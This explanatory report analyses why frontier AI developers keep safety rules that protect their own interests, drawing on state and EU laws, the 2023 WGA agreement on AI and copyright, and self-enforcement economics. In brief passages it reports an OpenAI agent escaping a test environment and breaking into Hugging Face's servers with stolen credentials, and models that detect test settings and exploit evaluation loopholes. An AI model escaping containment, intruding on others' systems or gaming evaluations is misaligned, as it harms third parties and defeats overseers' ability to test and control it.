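# AI safety rules that developers keep because the rules protect their own interests

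## AI developers, safety rules and the reasons for keeping them

AI safety rules are requirements for how a company builds, tests, guards and releases AI models, meant to prevent serious harm. Governments write some of them, and companies write others for themselves. Much of the debate is about how strict the rules should be, but a company also needs a reason to keep them, especially when a rival does not and nobody can easily check. Some rules protect a company's property, sales, position in court or insurance, so breaking them would harm the company more than keeping them. Such rules might need less policing than others and last longer.

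The developers discussed here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. They mostly sell access to their models. People subscribe to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and businesses pay by use to build a model into their own software or to run it as an agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to compete at this level. So a rule for frontier developers binds a few large companies that watch one another closely.

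### What the rules require

Most of these rules concern testing, safeguards against misuse, security, disclosure or delay.

Testing means looking for dangerous abilities before release, such as skill at breaking into computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate their models before public release. Safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards before releasing new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

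Security mostly means protecting the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief could use them to run the model. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found security measures in eight. One example of disclosure is the transparency report that California requires with each new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, among other things, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Delay means holding a model back from everyone or from most people. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations, because the model could reportedly find thousands of security holes in major operating systems on its own.

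The price of these duties varies enormously. A transparency report takes some staff time. A delay can hand months of sales to a competitor.

### Where the rules come from

An AI developer can write its own safety rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will use in response. It can also change the framework later. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

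Developers can also make agreements with one another. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge to withhold any model that poses unacceptable risks. No outside body can enforce that pledge. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts only while each party expects to do better by keeping it than by abandoning it.

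Contracts also give developers a reason to keep safety rules. An insurer can make its cover conditional on certain precautions, and a bank or hospital buying access to a model can include security requirements in the contract. A developer that breaks these terms may lose the cover or the customer.

Finally there are statutes, and three of them matter most here.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It also mandates reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and in November the state proposed adding state-set standards, compulsory outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting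 even stronger* (2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold and authorizes the state's Department of Financial Services to write and enforce further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but developers do not have to obey it until 1 January 2027.

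The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities; it already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the Act to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

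*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York. All three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, which the institute considers the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Only Illinois requires evaluation by an outside party. Legislators in California and New York included the same requirement in drafts but later removed it.

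These state laws blur the line between company policy and legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The state requires a developer to have a framework and follow it, but the developer decides most of what it contains. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals have failed while those that mirror industry practice have become law. The political process has therefore favoured rules that developers can accept, and some developers have lobbied for laws of this type.

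The fines are small for companies of this size. California's cannot exceed $1 million per violation. New York's legislature cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is about 0.2% of that revenue. The European ceiling of 3% is fifteen times as high, and the gap widens as revenue grows because California's maximum is a fixed amount. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and so would the bad publicity. Still, if the largest developers obey SB 53, the fine alone is unlikely to be the main reason.

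### Interest-backed rules and imposed rules

An interest-backed rule is one that a developer gains more by keeping than by breaking, whoever wrote it. The calculation leaves out any penalty that a public authority imposes for breaking that particular rule, because otherwise every well-enforced law would count as interest-backed, even if companies opposed it. It includes everything else the developer could lose, such as its trade secrets, its customers, its insurance cover, or a lawsuit from someone it has harmed. The terms on human authorship that Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023 are an example from outside the AI industry, since they also protected the studios' copyrights.

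An imposed rule is one that a developer did not choose and that an outside body can enforce. Some imposed rules serve the developer's interests and others do not, and the same is true of rules that developers choose for themselves. People often talk as if "imposed" and "in the company's interest" were opposites, which confuses who made a rule with whom it suits.

| | Interest-backed | Against the developer's interest |
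|---|---|---|
| Imposed from outside | The EU AI Act requires cybersecurity for the most capable models, whose theft would cost the developer its main asset | A US government directive of June 2026 closed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to people who are not US citizens, and so cut off customers |
| Chosen by the developer | A developer guards its model weights under its own safety framework | Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 and gave up the sales |

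The same conduct appears in both rows. Developers guard their model weights whether or not a law requires it, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, as did the US government within three months. It is therefore hard to tell from who wrote a rule whether it suits the company.

The placement of the April decision is debatable. A restricted release still brought Anthropic some users, perhaps a reputation for caution, and less risk of blame for a wave of break-ins. If those gains outweighed the lost sales, the decision belongs in the left column. CSIS interprets it as restraint that depended entirely on the developer's disposition, since no authority could have compelled it. Outsiders cannot see the company's own estimate of the costs, and the same problem affects almost any claim that a firm acted against its interest. Costs also change, so a precaution that is cheap when a developer leads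 the market may be expensive a year later. The rule then belongs in the other column, even though its wording is the same.

### Three reasons why a rule can pay

How fragile a rule is depends on why it pays.

Some safety rules, such as those for protecting model weights from theft, benefit a developer whatever its rivals do. If a thief copies the weights, the developer loses exclusive use of a model that was very expensive to train, and that loss is no smaller when rivals are careless. Developers therefore have a reason to protect their weights even without a treaty or pledge.

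Other rules, such as delaying a release for more testing, serve a developer's interests only while rivals keep them too. Suppose two developers have each finished a model whose safety they doubt, and each would accept three more months of testing to avoid a disaster that would damage the whole industry. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if one releases its model, the other loses sales and still faces the risk of a disaster. The Seoul pledge to withhold dangerous models has this weakness. CSIS notes that a different company, signatory or not, might have released a model like Mythos for commercial or strategic reasons.

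Developers can also benefit from keeping a safety rule because courts, insurers or customers may penalize them for breaking it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. Bonta alleges that the company is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety are deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the incident.

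The remedy Bonta seeks matters more here than the legal labels. He wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A fixed fine leaves a large company with most of what it gained by cutting corners, whereas an order to surrender profits takes away the gain. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. When the harm falls on outsiders, a developer has little financial reason to prevent it unless it is made to pay for it. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and if they fail, OpenAI's main losses will have been legal fees and embarrassment.

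### Keeping a rule, its durability and its additional effect

It helps to separate three questions: whether a developer keeps a rule, how long the rule lasts, and whether it changes what the developer does. A developer may keep a rule that soon disappears, or keep one for decades without ever changing its behavior as a result.

AI developers have a mediocre record of keeping the Seoul commitments. An outside tracker that CSIS cites gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

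A rule's durability is how long it stays in force and is obeyed as costs, competition and politics change. Making a rule a statute does not guarantee its durability. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments to the AI Act, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, judges that its main achievement was to give Brussels more time. The rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, a category separate from frontier models, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the United States, a draft federal bill of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years while adopting many of the same duties nationally. Its prospects are unclear, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity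 for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI legislation from the new Congress will have to survive a presidential veto.

A rule's additional effect is the difference between what a developer does under it and what the developer would have done without it. Rules that serve developers' own interests are most open to suspicion on this point, because developers might have done the same things anyway. If twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, a 2026 law requiring the largest of them to have one changed little on its first day. The law may have an effect later, if it stops a developer under pressure from dropping its framework. A study that covers only years without such pressure would miss this effect, even if it is large.

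A rule can greatly change what a developer does without making anyone safer. For example, it might lead a developer to run twice as many tests before each release. The extra tests could still miss a dangerous ability, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

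## The Hollywood writers' agreement and the studios' copyrights

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, with AI as one of the main issues. Reynolds's *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* explains that writers feared studios would generate first drafts by machine and hire people only to revise them, which pays far less than original work. In late September the union settled with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Some lawyers then noticed that the AI terms suited the studios too, because a script that a machine writes alone has no copyright in the United States. If they are right, a studio has reason to keep at least part of the agreement even when the union is not monitoring it.

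### What the 2023 agreement requires

The AI terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which the WGA (2023) published in full. They mostly concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that learn patterns from data and produce new content.

Under the article's opening definition, AI is not a person, so it is not a "writer", and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that union members write.

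Under the agreement, a studio may give a writer an unpublished AI draft and tell the writer to work from it, but the studio must disclose that AI produced the draft and must ignore the draft when it works out the writer's pay and credit. The draft does not count as "source material", as a novel would if the writer were adapting it. The studio also cannot use the draft as a reason to take away the writer's "separated rights", which belong to writers of original material and include payments for sequels.

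In one of the contract's examples, an AI draft affects neither pay nor credit. A studio gives Writer A a complete AI screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts from nothing. If the studio then asks Writer B to rewrite A's version, B can receive the lower minimum for a rewrite, and A's version counts when the parties settle B's credit.

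Under the agreement, writers who want to use AI themselves need the studio's consent and must follow its policies. The studio may refuse any use that could harm the "copyrightability" of the work. If it consents, the result counts as literary material. A studio cannot require a writer to use a program that generates script text, but it can require one that detects plagiarism.

The agreement has gaps. Reynolds points out that its pay and credit terms do not cover AI material that someone has already published, although the studios promised not to publish AI text just to avoid those terms. The two sides also did not settle whether studios may train AI on members' scripts, and each reserved its legal rights.

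### Why a script needs a human author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), issued in March, several weeks before the strike, limits copyright to the products of human creativity and compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose the rhymes or the words, so nobody owns the poem. A person who rewrites or arranges machine output can own those contributions but not the output itself, and must disclaim the machine's part when registering the work. The Office had just applied this reasoning to a graphic novel, accepting the author's text and the book as a whole but not the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

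The U.S. Copyright Office held to this position after a long consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of current systems, and that nobody has made the case for new legal protection of AI-generated content. By then the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, with each registration covering only the human contribution.

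The courts considered the question in a case brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist. He had tried to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in August 2023 and an appeals court did so in 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

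One of Thaler's failed arguments was that he owned the picture as an employer owns what its staff create, which is how studios own many of their scripts. The district court answered that there was no copyright to pass to him, even if he was the machine's employer, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required*. So a studio cannot acquire the copyright in an AI script by treating the AI as an employee.

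The Thaler rulings do not settle how much a human must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. Thaler had named the machine as sole author, and the courts held that he had waived the argument that he was the author himself. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since people can name themselves as authors of what their AI produces. That prediction seems hasty, because the Copyright Office does not accept prompting alone as authorship. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case was also not a ruling on the merits, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case.

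### The argument from the studios' copyrights

The fullest version of the argument comes from Andy Stroud, a lawyer at the firm Hanson Bridgett. Stroud, in *AI-created scripts are not ready for prime time (yet)*, asks why producers gave up a technology that could save them so much labour, and concludes that they "were not giving much away". His reasoning, with one unstated step filled in, runs like this:

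1. Studios own the scripts they film, and make money by controlling who can copy and reuse them.
2. A script written purely by a machine has no copyright.
3. Anyone can copy a script that has no copyright.
4. A studio would lose more from such copying than it would save on writers.
5. So a studio gains by keeping a human author.

The third premise is narrower than it looks. Stroud at first warns that people could pirate an AI-written series "with impunity", but then concedes that the finished programme might have copyright as a visual work. Directors, actors and editors are human, so copying the film would probably still be illegal. But the studio would lose control of the story, the dialogue and the characters, so a rival could film its own version or a sequel. That may not matter much for a one-off television movie, but control of those elements could be most of the value of a series that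 a studio hopes to turn into a franchise.

The fourth premise, the unstated one, is plausible for expensive productions. In mid-2025 the union minimum for writing a one-hour episode of prime-time network drama was $46,759, according to the WGA. Many writers earn more, but an hour of network drama costs millions of dollars to make, and saving one fee is a poor reason to put the rights at risk. The premise is weaker for cheap programmes that nobody would bother to copy.

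Susan Abramovitch, an entertainment lawyer at Gowling WLG, suggests that the studios may have found a way to use AI in scriptwriting and keep their copyrights, since a human has to revise whatever the AI produces. LRI Online's labour-relations commentary *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023) argues that the terms protect studios as much as writers and are not necessarily a union victory.

All of this is inferred from outside the studios. Stroud presents his explanation as a belief, and no studio appears to have confirmed it publicly. The closest thing to confirmation is in the contract, where the studios kept the right to reject AI use that endangers copyright. They were clearly thinking about the problem, but that does not establish that it was why they signed.

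In December 2023 the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association (2023), told the Copyright Office that commenters generally agreed that purely AI-generated works get no copyright. It also called some of the Office's decisions "overly rigid" and asked for a looser test, under which a work made with AI would qualify if it reflected a person's original conception. It did not want its members to have to disclaim the output of AI tools in their films. The studios were defending their copyrights but also trying to reduce the human work that copyright requires, which would give them less reason to keep a human author.

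### How much of the agreement copyright explains

Copyright gives a studio a reason to keep some of the terms and not others.

| Term in the 2023 agreement | Does copyright give a studio a reason to keep it? |
|---|---|
| AI does not count as a writer | Partly: it matches the law, but copyright depends on what people actually wrote |
| The studio tells a writer when a draft came from AI | Partly: the studio must keep track of AI text in order to register the script, but has no need to tell the writer |
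| An AI draft does not reduce the writer's pay or credit | No |
| A writer needs the studio's consent to use AI | Yes |
| The studio cannot make a writer use AI to write | Hardly: a careful studio might hold back anyway, but gains nothing from giving up the option |

The pay and credit terms are the hardest to reconcile with Stroud's account. A studio that pays Writer A a rewrite fee gets the same copyright in A's contribution as one that pays for a full screenplay. The writer gets the difference in price, which the union won by bargaining. Studios may well honour these terms to avoid arbitration or another strike, but in that case the union's strength makes them comply.

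The strike is also evidence that the studios conceded something. At the start they were unwilling to negotiate about AI at all, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The Copyright Office had already published its guidance by then, so the studios refused even though they had a copyright reason to agree. The first Thaler ruling came about five weeks before the settlement and may have made the concession easier, though it only confirmed what the Office had been telling applicants for decades. The length of the strike is weaker evidence, because pay and streaming were also in dispute.

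The refusal can be reconciled with the copyright argument. A studio can benefit from using human writers today without benefiting from a promise to do so, because the promise would still bind it if the law or the technology changed. The same could be true of a frontier developer that guards its model weights carefully but opposes a law requiring it to.

Another objection is that copyright law does not specifically protect screenwriters. It requires a human contribution, which a junior executive could supply as well as a union member. Article 72 also sets no minimum for human writing. A studio that commissioned a light polish of an AI screenplay and paid the full fee would comply with the agreement, but under the Copyright Office's approach it would hold copyright in little more than the polish. To own the rest, the studio would need more human writing than the agreement requires.

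That interest also depends on how likely the studio is to be found out. A studio could hide the AI text when it registers a script, and this might come out only if it later sued someone for copying. Abramovitch describes a different legal risk, from AI systems trained on other people's scripts without permission. Producers promise distributors that a script is original and infringes nobody's rights, and their insurance relies on similar assurances. Using such a system could put those promises and the insurance at risk, whatever the law says about human authorship.

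If machine-written scripts got copyright, the studios would lose most of their own reason to insist on a human author. The contract would still bind them until it expired. After that, the union would have to defend the same wording against companies with much more to gain from dropping it, and whether it kept the wording would depend on its bargaining power.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary by another law firm, Knobbe Martens, says Congress would probably have to act to make such a large change. A smaller change could have much the same effect. The Copyright Office tied its finding on prompts to the technology generally available at the time, so it could revise that finding as users gain finer control over what AI produces. If detailed prompting came to count as authorship, a studio would need a person to write the prompts, but that person would not necessarily have to be a screenwriter.

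### The 2026 renewal

The 2023 agreement ran until 1 May 2026. The writers and studios reached a new one in early April, without another writers' strike. NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported that it lasts four years, a year longer than usual.

The WGA (2026) text keeps all the 2023 terms that the parties did not amend, and in Article 72 they amended only the last paragraph. Studios already had to meet the union twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of AI. Now a studio must also notify the union in writing when it licenses members' scripts for AI training, and meet to discuss the licence if the union asks.

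The new duty applies only when an outside company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. A studio that trains its own internal system on the same scripts owes no notice under this clause. The meeting is to cover "remuneration, if any", so writers are not guaranteed a share.

The renewal is some evidence that the 2023 AI terms are durable. The union badly wanted money for its health fund, which was running short, and the studios agreed to put in a projected $280 million of new contributions over the four years. They could have asked for weaker AI terms in return, and perhaps they did, but the 2023 terms stayed in place. The published text does not record what either side proposed and withdrew.

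The renewal is weak evidence for the copyright explanation, though. The pay and credit terms also survived, and copyright gives studios no reason to keep those. The union's strength would explain the whole renewal, and so would inertia, because old terms carry over unless somebody bargains to change them. The law had also become firmer when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler a month before the deal, so nothing had weakened the studios' interest in human authorship. Renewal also doesn't show compliance, since studios could be breaking the disclosure rule without the union knowing. A better test would be a renewal after the law had loosened, when the studios' copyrights no longer depended on human writers. The earliest regular opportunity for that is in 2030, when the current agreement expires.

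## When an agreement enforces itself

Hollywood's writers can enforce their pay terms through arbitration or a strike, but AI developers often have no arbitrator for the promises they make to one another. In that case, a developer keeps its promise only if it would lose enough in the future by breaking it. Economists have worked out how large that loss must be.

The standard condition for a self-enforcing agreement comes from Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) considers parties who each decide whether to keep dealing with one another. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. (Present value is what future money is worth today, which is less than its face value.) No outsider decides whether anyone has broken the terms, works out damages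 or imposes a penalty. The injured party can only end the agreement. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, points out that it can do so only after discovering the violation.

So a cheat gains at once, and loses later or never.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose two developers have agreed to run an expensive safety test before each release. One of them could save a one-time amount *g* by skipping the test. If it does, there is a probability *p* that its rival finds out and ends the agreement, which would leave the developer worse off by *b* in every later period. The developer values a dollar one period from now at *d* dollars today, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Larger groups must also decide who will punish a developer that cheats.

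If the rival finds out, the losses are worth *d·b* + *d²·b* + *d³·b* and so on, which adds up to *d·b*/(1 − *d*). This happens only with probability *p*, so the developer keeps the rule if

*g* ≤ *p·d·b* / (1 − *d*)

Suppose *b* is $20 million and *p* is 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, the future losses are worth $180 million today. Half of that is $90 million, so the developer runs any test that costs less. If *d* is 0.6, the losses are worth only $30 million and the limit is $15 million. A developer facing a $50 million test would run it in the first case and skip it in the second, even though only *d* has changed.

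The limit doesn't change if the developer plans to skip every test until its rival catches it, because if one breach loses money on average, so does the next. But *b* has to be a net figure, because the developer also stops paying for the tests once the agreement collapses.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses a model with the same ingredients to study labour markets and AI governance. It assumes there are no false alarms while everyone cooperates. If there were, a developer that kept the rule could still lose the agreement, and would have less reason to keep it. The paper doesn't measure the discount factor or the chance of detection in either application, and the dollar figures above are invented. The formula can show which changes make cheating more attractive, but can't predict what a particular developer will do.

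### A race that may end soon

The discount factor, *d*, reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. Suppose interest rates alone would give a *d* of 0.9. If there is also a one-in-three chance each period that the AI race ends, with one developer so far ahead that old agreements and reputations no longer matter, *d* falls to 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. This moves the developer from the first case above to the second, even though its impatience hasn't changed.

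Experimenters use the same device. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each player chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. The unsafe choice moves a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and avoids a small cost. The final prize is 25 times the prize for a single round. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, which is equivalent to a *d* of 0.8. With that *d*, the limit in the example above would fall to $40 million, and the developer would skip the $50 million test.

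The end of the race might not remove the punishment, because a winner that still had to sell to banks and hospitals would still need their trust. A developer that expects its AI to make it independent of customers has a much lower *d* than one that expects ordinary competition to continue. Two companies with similar finances could therefore treat the same agreement differently, and outsiders would struggle to predict which would break it.

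### Secrecy

Secrecy lowers *p*, the chance of detection. If better concealment cuts *p* from 0.5 to 0.25, the patient developer's limit falls from $90 million to $45 million, so it too skips the $50 million test.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | Largest saving at which the developer keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developer | 0.5 | 0.9 | $90 million |
| The race may end soon | 0.5 | 0.6 | $15 million |
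| Breaches are easier to hide | 0.25 | 0.9 | $45 million |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.6 | $7.5 million |

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the patient developer can skip tests for three periods before its rival could notice, it saves the testing cost three times and its losses start later. The limit drops to about $27 million per test.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a fuller model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the main model, racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low. If the risk is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is easier to sustain when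 firms are more patient. It is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

In this model the firms hold back partly because they fear the disaster, so pacing depends less on punishment than in the simple formula. But they fear it only because they would lose their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to go slow.

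Anthropic made a conditional offer of this kind in 2026. According to Lawfare, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer commits Anthropic to little while nobody can verify a pause, but a developer that wanted to pause and was worried about a low *p* would also say this.

### What makes a reputation worth keeping

Customers can also punish a developer by leaving. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when that threat is enough to keep a seller honest if no court enforces its promises. They assume that buyers cannot judge quality before buying, but that if a firm cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period and avoid the firm.

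The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep a firm honest. Suppose a good product costs $10 to make and a shoddy one costs $7. If competition has pushed the price down to $10, an honest firm earns no profit, so it loses nothing if all its customers leave. Cheating would earn it a one-time gain of $3 a unit. If the price is $10.30 and the interest rate is 10%, the extra 30 cents in every future period is worth $3 today, just enough to offset the gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 25%, the price would have to be $10.75. Klein and Leffler describe this premium as "protection money" that buyers pay for good quality.

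High profits attract new firms, but these firms can't win customers with lower prices as they normally would, because buyers know a firm charging less would have a reason to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the company's name on it. Eventually the premium gives only a normal return on that spending, which works as collateral because a firm that cheats loses what it spent.

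By this logic, an AI developer's chips are poor collateral because another company would buy or rent them, and its brand name is better collateral. A price war would weaken the incentive to comply by reducing the profits a developer stands to lose, while fast growth would strengthen it. According to Klein and Leffler, firms that expect demand to grow need a smaller premium because they have more future sales to protect.

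The arrangement fails if the firm's closing date is known. In its last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who foresee this pay only what shoddy goods are worth. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too, and so on back to the start. No premium is high enough to prevent this, but a premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day. Similarly, a developer that might win the race in any given year is easier to keep honest than one that knows it will win in 2030.

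The model fits some AI safety rules much better than others. If an AI product leaks a bank's customer records, the bank knows the product is bad and can stop using it. If a developer skimps on safeguards against biological weapons, its customers may notice no difference, because most of the people at risk are not its customers. And if the public can't tell whose AI caused a disaster and blames AI companies in general, the careless developer bears only part of the loss.

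The timing of rewards can also help. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies deals in which one side can take the benefit and then shirk, like a worker who draws a wage and does nothing. In the most efficient deals, the worker's reward tends to come late, because a worker still waiting for it has more to lose by shirking. A bank could delay part of a developer's reward by offering a short contract first and a longer, better-paid one after several clean audits. The developer would have to trust the bank to keep its word. Ray questions whether employers would keep theirs, since their profits in the model fall to zero once the late rewards begin.

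### The self-enforcing range

Benjamin Klein, who co-wrote the work on price premiums, argued in a 1996 article that agreements that work for years can suddenly break down because circumstances move outside their "self-enforcing range". Within that range, a party would gain less from breaking the agreement than it would lose. In the example above, with *p* at 0.5, *d* at 0.9 and *b* at $20 million, the agreement stays within its range as long as skipping a test saves no more than $90 million. If the cost of testing rises to $100 million, the developer gains by breaking the agreement.

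Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, stresses that this need not involve deceit. People sign a contract knowing that it can't cover everything and that unexpected events may make it profitable for one of them to exploit the gaps. A developer that abandons a safety pledge may have meant it when it was easy to keep. Telser opens his 1987 chapter with an older version of this idea, a passage in which Machiavelli advises rulers that they need not keep a promise once their reasons for making it have gone.

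Klein's main example is the contract between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. This account follows Klein (2000), *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. In 1919 GM wanted Fisher to invest in plant for making closed bodies, but much of that plant would be of little use to other carmakers. Once Fisher had built it, GM could have threatened to leave unless Fisher cut its prices, which economists call a hold-up. To prevent this, GM promised to buy its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. That promise would have let Fisher overcharge, so the contract fixed the price at Fisher's variable costs, such as labour, plus 17.6%. The markup was presumably meant to cover Fisher's capital and overheads. GM also bought 60% of Fisher's shares, but a voting trust left the Fisher brothers in control until 1924.

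In this account, the contract worked well for five years, until demand jumped. GM's output rose by 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, while buyers across the industry switched from open cars to closed ones. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years. Fisher's variable costs grew faster than its capital, so a markup that had been reasonable became very generous.

GM also wanted Fisher to build a plant in Flint, Michigan, next to the Buick factory. Fisher refused and went on supplying Buick from Detroit, 57 miles away. It could add its 17.6% markup to the extra labour and transport costs, and GM could not take its business elsewhere. Fisher also had a legitimate worry, because the contract had only about four years left and a plant in Flint would have put it at GM's mercy when the contract expired. In 1926 GM bought the rest of the company.

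### The dispute over Fisher Body

Ronald Coase, who had visited GM as a student in the early 1930s, thought most of this was wrong. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, finds no evidence of a hold-up. Klein had earlier written that Fisher deliberately put its plants far from GM's, but Coase shows that in 1922 and 1923 Fisher built several plants right beside GM's. GM paid for some of these. The Fisher brothers also held senior posts at GM, and one of them ran Cadillac from 1925, so it seems unlikely that they were sabotaging the company. Coase attributes the merger to GM's wish to involve the brothers more closely in the company and to keep others from acquiring the remaining shares.

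Others also doubted the hold-up. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) describes the relationship before the merger as one of trust. Freeland went back to the primary sources in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*. According to Klein, Freeland accepts that the quarrel over Flint was a main reason for the purchase but finds Fisher's preference for Detroit understandable. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) lists other explanations of the merger, including better coordination of production and inventories.

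Klein replied in 2000 that Coase had looked at the wrong years. He argued that the plants beside GM's factories dated from the period when the contract worked, and that the trouble began in 1925. But by 2009 Klein had dated the hold-up to 1922 instead. In that version, Fisher built the plants GM wanted only after GM agreed to pay half of the additional capital cost. Fisher's profits rose because the markup stayed the same, even though it was partly meant to cover capital that Fisher no longer had to provide.

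In 2000 Klein described 1919 to 1924 as the years when the contract functioned as intended, but in 2009 he dated the hold-up to the middle of that period. If the self-enforcing range can explain a breakdown in either year, we can't learn much from the case about whether the idea is correct. It is still a good illustration of how a term that suits both sides when they sign can become very valuable to one of them.

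### How long an agreement lasts

An agreement lasts until circumstances leave its self-enforcing range. Suppose that happens with probability *q* in each period, and call the expected life *L*. The agreement lasts at least through the current period, and with probability 1 − *q* it continues into the next, where its expected remaining life is again *L*. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*q*. If *q* is 0.1, the agreement lasts ten periods on average. A few long-lived agreements pull that average up, though, and slightly fewer than half survive seven full periods.

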